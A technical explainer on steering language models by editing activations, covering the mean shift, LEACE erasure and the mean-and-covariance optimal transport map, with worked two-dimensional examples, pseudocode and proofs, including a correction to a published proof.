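# Steering language models by matching the mean and covariance of activations

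## What affine steering changes in a model

Affine steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its trained weights. Someone who wants less toxic text collects examples of toxic and non-toxic writing, records the model's activations on each, and finds a stretch plus a shift that moves the toxic activations to where the non-toxic ones lie. The model then runs with that operation built in. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2024) derives the operations of this kind that change the activations least, first when only the average has to match and then when the spread has to match too.

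### Texts as points in a cloud

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then computes a new list for every token, using information from the tokens around it. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, written h. Its length d is 768 in BERT-base, a small model from 2018, and 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. The model computes the probability of every possible next token directly from the last layer's activation, so changing h there changes those probabilities.

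Singh and colleagues ran each sentence through the model and kept only the activation of its last token, which in a left-to-right model is the only one that draws on the whole sentence. For toxicity, they used a public collection of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. Each comment's activation is a point in a space of d dimensions. The toxic comments form one cloud of points, called the source class, which steering is meant to move. The non-toxic comments form another, called the target class.

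A cloud's mean, μ0 for the source and μ1 for the target, is its centre. Its covariance describes its shape. For the source class,

Σ0 = E[(h − μ0)(h − μ0)ᵀ],

where E stands for the average over the class. This is a d-by-d table of numbers. The diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how far two coordinates rise and fall together. The same table gives the variance along any direction at all: for a direction u of length one, it is uᵀΣ0u. So the mean fixes where the cloud sits, and the covariance fixes how wide it is and which way it stretches. Plenty escapes both. A cloud made of two separate lumps can have exactly the mean and covariance of a single smooth one.

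The covariance is also much larger than the mean. With d = 768, the mean has 768 entries and the covariance has 295,296 distinct entries.

The working assumption is that models encode concepts such as sentiment, gender or truth as directions in activation space, which would explain why the position of a cloud of activations is related to toxicity. *Theoretical and Empirical Advances in Steering Neural Language Models* (Singh, 2025), a master's thesis that extends the 2024 paper, collects some of the evidence. In one study it cites, Tigges and colleagues found a single direction for sentiment, and removing it at certain tokens eliminated up to 76% of a model's performance on a standard sentiment test. This is stronger evidence than a classifier's success at predicting sentiment from the activations, because a model may encode information it never uses.

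### Affine maps and the mean shift

An affine map sends each activation h to Ah + b, where A is a d-by-d matrix and b is a vector. The matrix can stretch, squeeze, rotate or flatten the cloud of activations, and the vector shifts it. If the source class has mean μ0 and covariance Σ0, the mapped activations have mean Aμ0 + b and covariance AΣ0Aᵀ. The covariance doesn't depend on b because shifting the whole cloud doesn't change its shape.

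The simplest useful case, the mean shift, sets A to the identity matrix and b to μ1 − μ0. It moves every source activation by the same vector, so the source mean lands on the target mean. Practitioners call this difference in means a steering vector. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, write the general recipe as h + αs, where s is the difference in means and α is a strength the user picks. The mean shift is the case α = 1. At any other strength, the shifted source mean does not match the target mean.

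A mean shift doesn't change how widely activations spread, as a single coordinate shows. Suppose the coordinate averages 5 on toxic texts, with a standard deviation of 2, and 2 on non-toxic texts, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean shift subtracts 3 from every toxic value. Both classes now centre on 2, but the toxic values still spread twice as widely, so a value of 6 almost certainly comes from a toxic text. To remove that difference as well, the map needs a matrix A that reshapes the distribution.

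A steering map, as Singh and colleagues define it, changes only activations from the source class and leaves those from the target class unchanged. Activations have no class labels during generation, so in practice steering also requires a gate, which is a rule for guessing each activation's class and so selecting which ones to change.

### Erasing a concept

Steering grew out of concept erasure, an older line of work that edits activations so that two classes become indistinguishable. For example, someone training a classifier to predict a person's profession from a short biography may first want to remove gender from the activations so that the classifier cannot use it. Steering instead moves the activations of one class onto those of the other and leaves the other class unchanged.

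Work on erasure usually defines "indistinguishable" as affine guardedness. A linear classifier gives each activation h a score wᵀh + c, a weighted sum of its coordinates plus a constant. The activations are guarded if no linear classifier achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess under any convex loss function, such as squared error or logistic loss. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that the activations are guarded exactly when the class means are equal.

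To prove this, suppose first that both classes have the same mean m. Any linear score wᵀh + c then averages wᵀm + c in both classes. By Jensen's inequality, replacing the score with that constant never increases the average of a convex loss, so no linear classifier beats the best constant guess. Now suppose the means differ. The score (μ1 − μ0)ᵀh is then higher on average in the target class, so regressing the class label on it gives a nonzero slope and a lower squared error than any constant guess.

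Equal class means are a weak condition, and it is easy to read too much into the guarantee they give. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) lists several gaps. The means are equal on the data used to compute the edit, but may not be on new data. Nonlinear classifiers may still recover the concept, as they would from the leftover spread in the one-coordinate example. A linear score can also still rank texts by class. Suppose every source text scores 0, while nine target texts in ten score 1 and the tenth scores −9. Both classes average 0, yet a target text outscores a source text nine times out of ten. With classes of equal size, a cut-off at 0.5 would label 95% of the texts correctly. The theorem still holds because it concerns convex losses, which penalize the −9 heavily, and accuracy is not a convex loss.

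He and colleagues also found a limitation of erasure that matters for work on bias. After they erased one attribute, the presence of a chest tube, from a model's activations on chest X-rays, the tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. This is possible because activations with and without the tube can have the same mean across all patients but different means within every diagnosis.

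Many edits achieve guardedness, including setting every activation to zero, which ruins the model. Belrose and colleagues looked for the affine map that equalises the class means with the smallest average squared change to the activations. They found a closed formula for it, which they named LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). LEACE first rescales the activations of both classes together so that they have the same spread in every direction, a step known as whitening. It then removes the variation along the one direction in which the class means differ, and undoes the rescaling. The same map applies to every activation, so labels are needed only to compute it. A common shortcut skips the whitening and subtracts each activation's component along the steering vector. Gaintseva and colleagues proved that this shortcut coincides with LEACE when the activations of both classes together already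 have mean zero and the same spread in every direction.

### Why erasing toxicity need not reduce it

For gender in a profession classifier, it hardly matters where the two classes meet as long as they meet. For toxicity the meeting point matters a great deal. LEACE keeps the overall mean of the data fixed, and both class means land on it. If half the texts are toxic, that point is midway between the classes, and the non-toxic activations have moved towards the toxic ones just as far as the toxic ones have moved towards them. (If only a tenth of the texts are toxic, the meeting point lies nine tenths of the way to the non-toxic mean, and erasure starts to look a good deal like steering.)

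The difference between erasure and the mean shift is clearest when the class of every text is known. Belrose worked out this case in a post for EleutherAI, a research organisation. With balanced classes, the least-change erasure moves each class half of the difference in means towards the other. The mean shift moves the source class by the whole difference and leaves the target class in place. If D is the distance between the means, the average squared movement is D²/4 for erasure and twice that, D²/2, for the mean shift, which moves half the activations the full distance.

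According to the same post, edits that depend on the class label can increase the information about the label that a nonlinear classifier could extract, because the edit itself leaves a trace of the label. LEACE cannot do this because it applies the same affine map to every activation, but a steering map with a gate could.

Singh and colleagues argue against erasing toxicity because a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from non-toxic text has no means of preferring non-toxic text, and might even write toxic text more often. They did not measure this effect, and their comparison of detoxification methods includes no erasure method.

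The mean shift also equalises the class means, so by the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, it removes the linear distinction at the edited layer as thoroughly as LEACE does. The two methods differ in where they move the activations. Erasure can also move activations towards a chosen class. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training a model until a small classifier can no longer tell its activations on toxic continuations from those on harmless ones, which is a form of erasure. The training also ties the model's behaviour on harmless text to a frozen copy of the original, so the toxic activations have to move towards the harmless ones. If the activations that feed the output match those of a harmless continuation, the probabilities for the next word match as well.

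Separate evidence suggests that a model's representation of toxicity is worth keeping. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a small open model, Olmo-1B, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus a varying share of posts from the forum 4chan, from none up to 25%. Linear classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the activations of models trained on 4chan posts. These models wrote more toxic text without steering, but when steered away from toxicity, they wrote less of it than steered models trained only on clean text, at least up to a certain share of toxic data. This suggests that a clearly represented concept is easier to steer, but the experiment did not involve erasure, so it supports the argument of Singh and colleagues only indirectly.

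*Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) gives a more practical reason, which is that a detoxified model should still be able to explain why a slur is harmful or where a swear word comes from. The paper tests this by asking a steered version of Google's Gemma 2 such questions. Based on a manual reading of the answers, it judges that the model kept its knowledge at moderate steering strengths, though some of the offensive words came out garbled. Steering at a late layer makes this plausible, since it leaves the earlier layers' computation unchanged.

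### Two maps, and what a user needs to know about them

Singh and colleagues kept the requirement from erasure that the class means be equal, and added the condition that only the source class may move. They found that, among the affine maps that satisfy both, the mean shift makes the smallest average squared change. This result gave a reason for adding steering vectors, which people had been doing for some years because it worked.

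Their second map also matches the covariance. Many matrices A turn one covariance into another, because a cloud of activations can be rotated in ways that leave its overall shape intact. Singh and colleagues choose the one that changes the activations least, and call the result MiMiC, for "minimally modified counterfactuals", or more plainly, the mean-and-covariance map. Its formula was already known from optimal transport, where it gives the way to turn one Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution into another with the least average squared distance moved.

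The term "counterfactuals" slightly overstates what the map does. The map gives the activations of toxic comments the mean and covariance of the non-toxic ones, but this does not guarantee that a given toxic comment lands on the activation the model would have computed for a polite version of the same comment. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) make this criticism of the whole approach in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, and Ravfogel also co-wrote the original paper. Gaintseva and colleagues likewise treat the approach as a way of matching distributions, which differs from their own goal of replacing one concept with another while disturbing everything else as little as possible.

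Matching the covariance as well as the mean adds nothing if the two clouds of activations already have the same shape. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) points out that the optimal transport map between Gaussians with equal covariances is a plain shift. The covariance's 295,296 extra numbers are useful only if the shapes differ in a way that affects the output. The proof that the map is optimal also assumes that the clouds are Gaussian, and a model's activations may not be. Singh and colleagues tested both the plain shift and the map that also matches covariance on gender and dialect bias in classifiers and on toxicity in generated text. Matching the covariance helped with gender and toxicity but made little difference with dialect.

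## Computing the map, with a worked example

The mean-and-covariance map sends a source activation h to

T(h) = μ1 + A(h − μ0), where A = Σ0^(−1/2) (Σ0^(1/2) Σ1 Σ0^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ0^(−1/2).

This expands to the affine map Ah + b, where b = μ1 − Aμ0. Computing it requires only the two means and the two covariances, and no training. Singh and colleagues credit the formula to a 1984 paper by Knott and Smith. *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices* (Bhatia, Jain and Lim, 2017) traces the same results to Olkin and Pukelsheim and to Dowson and Landau.

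With a single coordinate, the covariances are ordinary variances and A simplifies to σ1/σ0, the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. In the earlier one-coordinate example (mean 5 and standard deviation 2 for toxic texts, 2 and 1 for non-toxic ones), the map halves each toxic value's distance from 5 and re-centres the result on 2. A toxic value of 9 goes to 4, whereas the mean shift sends it to 6. The matrices in the full formula do the same rescaling when coordinates vary together.

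### Square roots of matrices

A square root of a matrix S is a matrix R with RR = S. A covariance matrix has several square roots. For example, the roots of the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1 include the diagonal matrices with entries ±2 and ±1. Only one root is positive semidefinite, meaning that it is symmetric and gives no direction a negative variance. S^(1/2) denotes that root, and S^(−1/2) denotes its inverse, which exists if the cloud of activations has some spread in every direction.

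For a diagonal matrix, S^(1/2) is the square root of each entry, but this doesn't work for any other matrix. For example, the square root of [[17, 6], [6, 5]], the matrix with rows (17, 6) and (6, 5), is [[4, 1], [1, 2]], because multiplying [[4, 1], [1, 2]] by itself gives the original matrix. Taking the square root of each entry would put 2.45 off the diagonal instead of 1. This is an easy mistake to make in Python, because NumPy's sqrt works entry by entry, while SciPy's sqrtm computes the matrix root.

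One way to compute the root is to find the perpendicular directions along which the cloud varies independently (the eigenvectors), take the square root of the variance along each, and rebuild the matrix from the same directions with these new values. For a two-by-two matrix, a shortcut works by hand. The root is (S + sI)/t, where I is the identity matrix, s is the square root of the determinant, and t = √(trace + 2s). The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. For [[17, 6], [6, 5]], the determinant is 85 − 36 = 49 and the trace is 22, so s = 7 and t = 6, and the root is [[24, 6], [6, 12]]/6 = [[4, 1], [1, 2]].

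### The formula step by step

Take a model with only two coordinates and these statistics:

- source class: μ0 = (1, 0), Σ0 = [[4, 0], [0, 1]]
- target class: μ1 = (3, 1), Σ1 = [[4.25, 3], [3, 5]]

The source cloud is twice as wide along the first coordinate as along the second, and its coordinates are uncorrelated. The target cloud is slightly wider along the second coordinate, and its coordinates are positively correlated.

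Since Σ0 is diagonal, Σ0^(1/2) = [[2, 0], [0, 1]]. Multiplying Σ1 by it on both sides gives the inner matrix [[17, 6], [6, 5]], whose root is M = [[4, 1], [1, 2]]. Multiplying M on both sides by Σ0^(−1/2) = [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]] gives

A = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 2]], and b = μ1 − Aμ0 = (2, 0.5).

The formula acts from right to left on the source activation (1, 2). Subtracting the source mean gives (0, 2). Multiplying by Σ0^(−1/2) whitens the activation, meaning that it rescales the source cloud to have variance 1 in every direction. This point stays at (0, 2) because its first coordinate is zero and the source's second coordinate already has variance 1. Multiplying by M gives (2, 4), and multiplying by Σ0^(−1/2) again gives (1, 4). Adding the target mean gives (4, 5). The mean shift adds only μ1 − μ0 = (2, 1), which sends the same activation to (3, 3).

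The covariance can be followed along the same route. It is the identity after whitening. After the multiplication by M it is MM, which is Σ0^(1/2) Σ1 Σ0^(1/2) by the definition of M. The last factor of Σ0^(−1/2) cancels the outer roots on both sides and leaves Σ1. In the example, AΣ0 = [[4, 0.5], [2, 2]], and multiplying that by A gives [[4.25, 3], [3, 5]], the target covariance exactly. (A is symmetric, so AΣ0A is the same as AΣ0Aᵀ.)

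The square roots in the formula for A come from solving AΣ0A = Σ1 for a symmetric, positive A. Multiplying both sides by Σ0^(1/2) on the left and right turns the left-hand side into the square of Σ0^(1/2) A Σ0^(1/2), so that matrix must be a square root of Σ0^(1/2) Σ1 Σ0^(1/2). As *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) points out, it is also symmetric and positive, and a matrix has only one such root. Multiplying that root by Σ0^(-1/2) on the left and right gives the formula for A.

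Bhatia and colleagues describe A as the geometric mean of Σ0^(−1) and Σ1. For plain numbers, the geometric mean of 1/σ0² and σ1² is σ1/σ0, which matches the one-coordinate answer. Their identities also yield a shorter expression, A = Σ0^(−1) (Σ0Σ1)^(1/2), which is useful for checking a result. Σ0Σ1 is not symmetric in general, so the root here is the one with positive eigenvalues. In the example, Σ0Σ1 = [[17, 12], [3, 5]] has the root [[4, 2], [0.5, 2]]. Multiplying this root by Σ0^(−1) divides its first row by 4 and gives the same A as before.

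If both covariances equal Σ, the inner matrix is Σ^(1/2) Σ Σ^(1/2) = Σ², its square root is Σ, and A = Σ^(−1/2) Σ Σ^(−1/2) = I. The map is then h + μ1 − μ0, the mean shift.

### How far the activations move

The map moves an activation h by (μ1 − μ0) + (A − I)(h − μ0). The first part is the same for every activation. The second averages to zero over the source class, so when the movement is squared and averaged, the cross term between the two parts drops out. What remains is

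‖μ1 − μ0‖² + tr Σ0 + tr Σ1 − 2 tr(AΣ0),

where tr stands for the trace. For the least-change A, tr(AΣ0) equals the trace of M. The three trace terms then make up the squared Bures distance, a measure of how far apart two covariance matrices are.

In the example, the means contribute 2² + 1² = 5 and the covariances contribute 5 + 9.25 − 2 × 6 = 2.25 (a Bures distance of 1.5), for a total of 7.25. This total is the average squared distance that the full map moves activations in the source class. Single activations can be far from the average. For example, the full map moves (1, 2) a squared distance of 18. The mean shift moves every activation the same squared distance, 5.

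### Other maps on the same numbers

Many matrices match the covariance, because whitening gives the source activations equal variance in every direction, and rotating them afterward doesn't change that. With d = 768, the matrix A has 589,824 entries, and matching the covariance imposes 295,296 conditions. The remaining 294,528 degrees of freedom are the angles of the rotation.

With two coordinates there is only one angle, θ, and in the example the covariance part of the cost is 14.25 − 12 cos θ. The least-change map has θ = 0. Mirror images also match the covariance, but their costs are all above 8.5. The table compares several maps that people use or might arrive at by accident. Each also moves the mean from μ0 to μ1, which adds 5 to its cost.

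| Map | Matrix | Resulting covariance | Cost beyond the 5 | (1, 2) goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[4, 0], [0, 1]] | 0 | (3, 3) |
| Rescaling each coordinate | [[1.03, 0], [0, 2.24]] | [[4.25, 0], [0, 5]] | 1.53 | (3, 5.47) |
| Mean-and-covariance map | [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 2]] | [[4.25, 3], [3, 5]] | 2.25 | (4, 5) |
| Whitening then recolouring | [[0.96, 0.74], [0.37, 2.11]] | [[4.25, 3], [3, 5]] | 2.34 | (4.49, 5.22) |
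| Cholesky factors | [[1.03, 0], [0.73, 1.70]] | [[4.25, 3], [3, 5]] | 2.61 | (3, 4.40) |
| −A in place of A | [[−1, −0.5], [−0.5, −2]] | [[4.25, 3], [3, 5]] | 26.25 | (2, −3) |

Rescaling each coordinate separately takes little compute because it doesn't match the covariance between them. Both coordinates get the right variance, but their covariance stays at 0, while the target's is 3. Along the diagonal direction, where both coordinates rise together, the target has a variance of 7.63 and the rescaled source only 4.63.

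Whitening then recolouring multiplies by Σ1^(1/2) Σ0^(−1/2), which makes the source cloud round and then gives it the target's shape. This matches the covariance, but in this example it also rotates the whitened cloud by about 7 degrees, which is unnecessary. If the two clouds stretch along the same perpendicular axes, the rotation is zero and the result is the same as the least-change map. The difference can be large when long, thin clouds lie at an angle to each other. For two centred clouds at 45 degrees, each with standard deviations of 10 and 1 along its axes, whitening then recolouring moves points by a mean squared distance of 81, compared with 56.4 for the least-change map.

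The Cholesky map replaces each symmetric root with a triangular one, which is quick to compute, but the result depends on the order of the coordinates. Listing the second coordinate first raises the cost from 2.61 to 3.52 and sends (1, 2) to (5.68, 5.47). The coordinates of an activation have no natural order, so this dependence is undesirable in a steering map.

The map −A reshapes the cloud and also reflects every activation through the mean. It moves activations at least as far, in mean squared distance, as any other linear map that matches the covariance. It would still pass a test that checked only the mean and covariance of the steered activations.

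### Colour transfer and domain adaptation

The same choice between maps arose earlier in image editing. Pitié and Kokaram (2007), in *The Linear Monge-Kantorovitch Linear Colour Mapping for Example-Based Colour Transfer*, studied how to give one photograph the colours of another. The pixels of the photograph being recoloured, each a point with red, green and blue coordinates, form the source cloud, and the example image supplies the target mean and covariance. They showed that the linear maps matching those statistics differ from each other only by a rotation or reflection. They then compared the maps in the table above, except the mean shift and −A, on a picture of a house. Judged by eye, rescaling each channel separately did poorly. The Cholesky map turned some of the grass violet, and whitening then recolouring left a pink trace on it, but the least-change map produced neither tint.

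Pitié and Kokaram worried that one of the other maps might get the overall proportions of colour right but turn black pixels white and white pixels black, as −A would. The least-change map cannot do this. Since A is symmetric and positive, the map always turns the difference between two points by less than 90 degrees. They describe the effect as the brightest areas staying brightest, which is a little too strong for a map that mixes coordinates. In the two-coordinate example, (1.5, 0) has a larger first coordinate than (1, 2), but the map sends them to (3.5, 1.25) and (4, 5), which reverses their order on that coordinate.

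Whitening then recolouring is also used in domain adaptation, where a classifier trained on one kind of data has to work on another, such as photographs from a different source. *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2015) used it under the name CORAL, short for correlation alignment. In *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016), Sun, Feng and Saenko scale all features to mean zero and variance one, transform the labelled source features to match the target covariance, and train the classifier on the result. The method needs no labels from the target domain. *The CORAL+ Algorithm for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of PLDA* (2018) builds on the same matrix to recognise speakers by voice.

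CORAL's objective measures only the mismatch between the two covariances and has no term for how far the features move, so every map in the table that produces the right covariance, including −A, would give an objective value of zero. *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation* (2019) uses the least-change map for the same task on images.

More recent work applies the least-change formula to activations. *From Suppression to Repair* (2026) uses it to move a vision-language model's activations from cases where the model describes objects that are not in the picture towards cases where it describes the picture faithfully. *Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth* (2026) fits the map between the activations at one layer and those at the next, to measure how much of the model's own computation is a shift and a stretch of the whole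 cloud. At the exit of Pythia-160m, a small open model, the map accounted for 39% of the movement, and the remaining 61% was rearrangement that the means and covariances do not capture.

### Pseudocode and software

The whole computation is short:

```
input:  X0, source activations, one per row
        X1, target activations, one per row

μ0, μ1 = mean of the rows of X0, of X1
Σ0, Σ1 = covariance of the rows of X0, of X1
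R      = matrix_sqrt(Σ0)
R_inv  = inverse(R)
M      = matrix_sqrt(R · Σ1 · R)
A      = R_inv · M · R_inv
b      = μ1 − A · μ0

to steer a source activation h:  A · h + b
```

Singh and colleagues used the implementation in Python Optimal Transport, a free library. Gnassounou and Flamary's code, in *Source code for ot.gaussian*, follows these steps almost line for line. The function `bures_wasserstein_mapping` takes the two means and covariances and returns A and b. A second function, `empirical_bures_wasserstein_mapping`, takes the activations and by default adds 0.000001 to every variance, so that the inverse exists even when the activations don't vary in some direction.

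The library stores activations as rows and computes hA + b instead of Ah + b. For the least-change map the two agree, because A is symmetric. The matrix for whitening then recolouring is not symmetric, so it must be transposed when switching between the two conventions. Sun and colleagues write their version for rows, so their code multiplies by the inverse square root of the source covariance first and the square root of the target covariance second.

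Checking that A is symmetric and that AΣ0A equals Σ1 up to rounding catches most mistakes. The symmetry check would catch a misprint in the appendix of *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, which gives the last exponent in the formula as 1/2 instead of −1/2 (the main text has it right). With the numbers above, the misprinted formula gives [[4, 0.5], [2, 2]], which is not symmetric. It is also worth testing the code on data with a known answer, such as PythonOT's example *Linear OT mapping estimation*. Its target points are a new sample from the same ring-shaped distribution as the source, transformed by the matrix [[1.5, 0.7], [0.7, 1.5]] and a shift. That matrix is symmetric and positive definite, so a correct implementation should recover it up to sampling noise, even though the distribution is far from Gaussian.

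Computing time is rarely an obstacle. The matrix roots and the inverse take time that grows with the cube of d, but Sun and colleagues report that whitening and recolouring features with 4,096 coordinates took less than a minute on an ordinary laptop. Activations in Llama 2 7B have the same number of coordinates.

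## When the closed-form map is optimal

Singh and colleagues judge a steering map T by the average squared distance it moves source activations, E‖T(h) − h‖². By this measure, the mean shift and the mean-and-covariance map are both optimal for any activation distribution with finite covariance. The Gaussian assumption matters only for the stronger claim that the mean-and-covariance map turns the whole source distribution into the whole target distribution with the least possible movement.

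### The mean shift

Write Δ = T(h) − h for the displacement of an activation. The average squared length of any random vector equals the squared length of its average plus its total variance:

E‖Δ‖² = ‖E[Δ]‖² + E‖Δ − E[Δ]‖².

If the mapped activations have mean μ1, then E[Δ] = μ1 − μ0, so the choice of T affects only the second term. That term is zero exactly when T moves every activation by the same vector, μ1 − μ0, which is the mean shift. This holds whether or not T is affine, so no nonlinear map does better.

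Singh and colleagues prove the result for affine maps by setting derivatives to zero. This gives AΣ0 = Σ0, which forces A = I if Σ0 is invertible. If the source activations don't vary in some directions, A can act in any way on those directions. The full set of solutions is then A = I + X(I − P), where P is the projection onto the directions in which the source does vary and X is an arbitrary matrix. Singh and colleagues mistakenly write (I − P)X instead of X(I − P), which includes maps that scatter the source activations and so move them further than the mean shift does.

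### Matching the covariance as well

Suppose now that Σ0 and Σ1 are both invertible and that the map has to reach the target covariance too, so AΣ0Aᵀ = Σ1. As before, the average squared movement is

‖μ1 − μ0‖² + tr Σ0 + tr Σ1 − 2 tr(AΣ0).

Only the last term depends on A, so the best A maximizes tr(AΣ0). *From Suppression to Repair* gives a similar short proof for any source distribution.

The first step is to describe every matrix that meets the constraint. Given such an A, define Q = Σ1^(−1/2) A Σ0^(1/2). Then

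QQᵀ = Σ1^(−1/2) AΣ0Aᵀ Σ1^(−1/2) = Σ1^(−1/2) Σ1 Σ1^(−1/2) = I,

so Q is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects the cloud without changing any lengths. Solving for A gives

A = Σ1^(1/2) Q Σ0^(−1/2).

Conversely, every orthogonal Q gives a matrix A that meets the constraint. The expression, read from right to left, whitens the source activations, applies Q, and then gives them the target covariance. Setting Q = I gives whitening followed by recolouring.

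Next, substitute this expression into the trace. Because the trace of a product doesn't change when its last factor moves to the front,

tr(AΣ0) = tr(Σ1^(1/2) Q Σ0^(1/2)) = tr(QN), where N = Σ0^(1/2) Σ1^(1/2).

The problem is now to choose the orthogonal matrix Q that makes tr(QN) largest. The singular value decomposition factors N as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with entries s1, …, sd. These entries, the singular values, are all positive because N is invertible. Moving Vᵀ to the front gives

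tr(QN) = tr(RS) = r1s1 + … + rdsd, where R = VᵀQU

and r1, …, rd are the diagonal entries of R. As a product of orthogonal matrices, R is orthogonal, so each of its columns has length one and none of its entries exceeds 1. The trace is therefore at most s1 + … + sd. It reaches that value only if every ri equals 1, which makes R the identity and Q = VUᵀ.

It remains to check that this Q gives the closed formula. Since NNᵀ = Σ0^(1/2) Σ1 Σ0^(1/2) = US²Uᵀ, the inner square root of the formula is M = USUᵀ. Since Σ1^(1/2) = Σ0^(−1/2)N = Σ0^(−1/2)USVᵀ,

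A = Σ0^(−1/2) USVᵀ · VUᵀ · Σ0^(−1/2) = Σ0^(−1/2) M Σ0^(−1/2).

The best Q is unique, so the best A is too. In the worked example, the singular values are 4.41 and 1.59, which sum to 6, the trace of M.

*Gaussian Optimal Transport Beyond Brenier's Theorem* (Yun and Zemel, 2025) uses the same trace inequality and allows any matrix F with FFᵀ = Σ0 in place of the symmetric root of Σ0. For every such F, the expression (Fᵀ)^(−1) (FᵀΣ1F)^(1/2) F^(−1) equals the same A. F can therefore be the triangular Cholesky factor of Σ0, which Yun and Zemel describe as faster and more stable to compute than the symmetric root. The Cholesky map in the earlier comparison is different because it uses triangular factors of both covariances.

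### An error in the published proof

Singh and colleagues give a different proof of the covariance result, but it doesn't work. In the appendix, they argue that the problem is convex, set the derivatives to zero, and check that the formula satisfies the covariance constraint. They add that the objective is irrelevant because the constraints alone determine the solution.

A one-dimensional example refutes both statements. Suppose the source has variance 1, the target has variance 4, and both means are zero. The constraint is then A² = 4, which has the solutions A = 2 and A = −2. This set isn't convex, because the midpoint, A = 0, gives a variance of 0. The constraint also doesn't determine A uniquely. The average squared movement is (A − 1)², which is 1 for A = 2 and 9 for A = −2, so minimizing it selects A = 2.

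The mistake in the proof is to treat the set of A satisfying AΣ0Aᵀ = Σ1 as convex. The set would be convex if AΣ0Aᵀ only had to be at most Σ1, because AΣ0Aᵀ is a convex function of A in the matrix sense. But relaxing the equality in this way wouldn't fix the proof. In the one-coordinate case, requiring a variance of at most 4 allows every A from −2 to 2, and the least movement is then at A = 1, which leaves the variance at 1 instead of 4.

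Without convexity, a point where the derivatives are zero need not be the minimum. Every symmetric solution of AΣ0A = Σ1 meets the zero-derivative condition. If the eigenvalues of M are all different, there are 2^d of these solutions, one for each choice of signs for the square roots of the eigenvalues. The least-change map uses all the positive roots, but its negative, which uses all the negative roots, also meets the condition.

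The theorem still holds, by the trace argument above, and work that used the formula does not need to be redone. The constraint determines A if A must also be positive definite, as in the earlier derivation of the formula and in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*.

### Why a nonlinear map cannot do better

The trace argument compares only affine maps. A nonlinear map has far more freedom, but a proof of a few lines shows that it can't reach the same mean and covariance with less movement than the best affine map.

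Let T be any map whose output has mean μ1 and covariance Σ1. Write x = h − μ0 and y = T(h) − μ1 for the centred activation before and after. The average squared movement is

‖μ1 − μ0‖² + tr Σ0 + tr Σ1 − 2E[xᵀy],

so the question is how large E[xᵀy] can be. Take the closed-form A. A squared length is never negative, so ‖A^(1/2)x − A^(−1/2)y‖² ≥ 0, and expanding this gives

2xᵀy ≤ xᵀAx + yᵀA^(−1)y.

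Averaging both sides gives 2E[xᵀy] ≤ tr(AΣ0) + tr(A^(−1)Σ1). Since Σ1 = AΣ0A, the two traces are equal and the bound is 2 tr(AΣ0), which the closed-form map achieves. The two sides are equal only if y = Ax for essentially every activation, so any other matching map moves the source activations more.

The inequality is one half of a duality from Olkin and Pukelsheim's *The Distance between Two Random Vectors with Given Dispersion Matrices* (1982). They showed that the largest possible 2E[xᵀy] equals the smallest possible tr(SΣ0) + tr(S^(−1)Σ1) over positive definite matrices S, at least when both covariances are invertible. They wanted to build pairs of Gaussian vectors that are as close together as possible, but the calculation uses only the covariances. As their paper was going to press, they noticed that Dowson and Landau had just solved the same problem from another starting point in *The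 Fréchet distance between multivariate normal distributions* (1982).

The proof never uses the fact that y is a function of x. It holds for any way of pairing points from one distribution with points from another, including pairings that split the probability at one source point among several destinations. So for any two distributions, the squared transport distance is at least

‖μ1 − μ0‖² + (Bures distance)².

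This is Gelbrich's bound, named after the mathematician who also worked out when the two sides are equal. *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors* (Hamm and Korzeniowski, 2023) derives the same inequality from Dowson and Landau's result. By this bound, any method that makes the source class fully match the target class, including a neural network, has to move the activations at least this far on average.

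### When the whole distributions match

Gelbrich's bound is exact only if y = Ax, which requires the mean-and-covariance map to carry the whole source distribution onto the target distribution, not just match its mean and covariance.

If the source and target activations are both Gaussian, the closed-form map is the optimal transport map. It matches the whole distribution, because an affine map turns a Gaussian into another Gaussian, and a mean and a covariance determine a Gaussian completely. Olkin and Pukelsheim's and Dowson and Landau's results imply that the map is optimal, and Knott and Smith showed it in 1984.

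Gelbrich extended this to elliptical distributions, which are stretched and shifted versions of distributions that look the same in every direction from their centre. Gaussians are elliptical, and so are uniform distributions over an ellipsoid and the heavy-tailed Student-t distributions. Elliptical families differ in their radial profile, the rate at which probability falls off with distance from the centre once the stretching is undone. An affine map doesn't change this profile, so if both classes have the same profile, an affine map that matches the mean and covariance also matches the whole distribution.

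Transport theory gives a more general test. A map is optimal for squared distance if it is the gradient of a convex function (restated in Ansari and Rüschendorf, 2026, *Quadratic Wasserstein transport for elliptical distributions*). The closed-form map is the gradient of ½hᵀAh + bᵀh, which is convex because A is positive definite. So for any source distribution, the map is the optimal way to reach the distribution it produces. It fails to be an optimal map to the target only when that distribution differs from the target.

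Hamm and Korzeniowski point out that the same test excludes rotations. A rotation is therefore not optimal even when the target cloud is a rotated copy of the source cloud. In the earlier example of two long, thin clouds at 45 degrees to each other, rotation moves the points a mean squared distance of 59.2. If the clouds are Gaussian, the closed-form map produces the same target cloud with a mean squared distance of 56.4.

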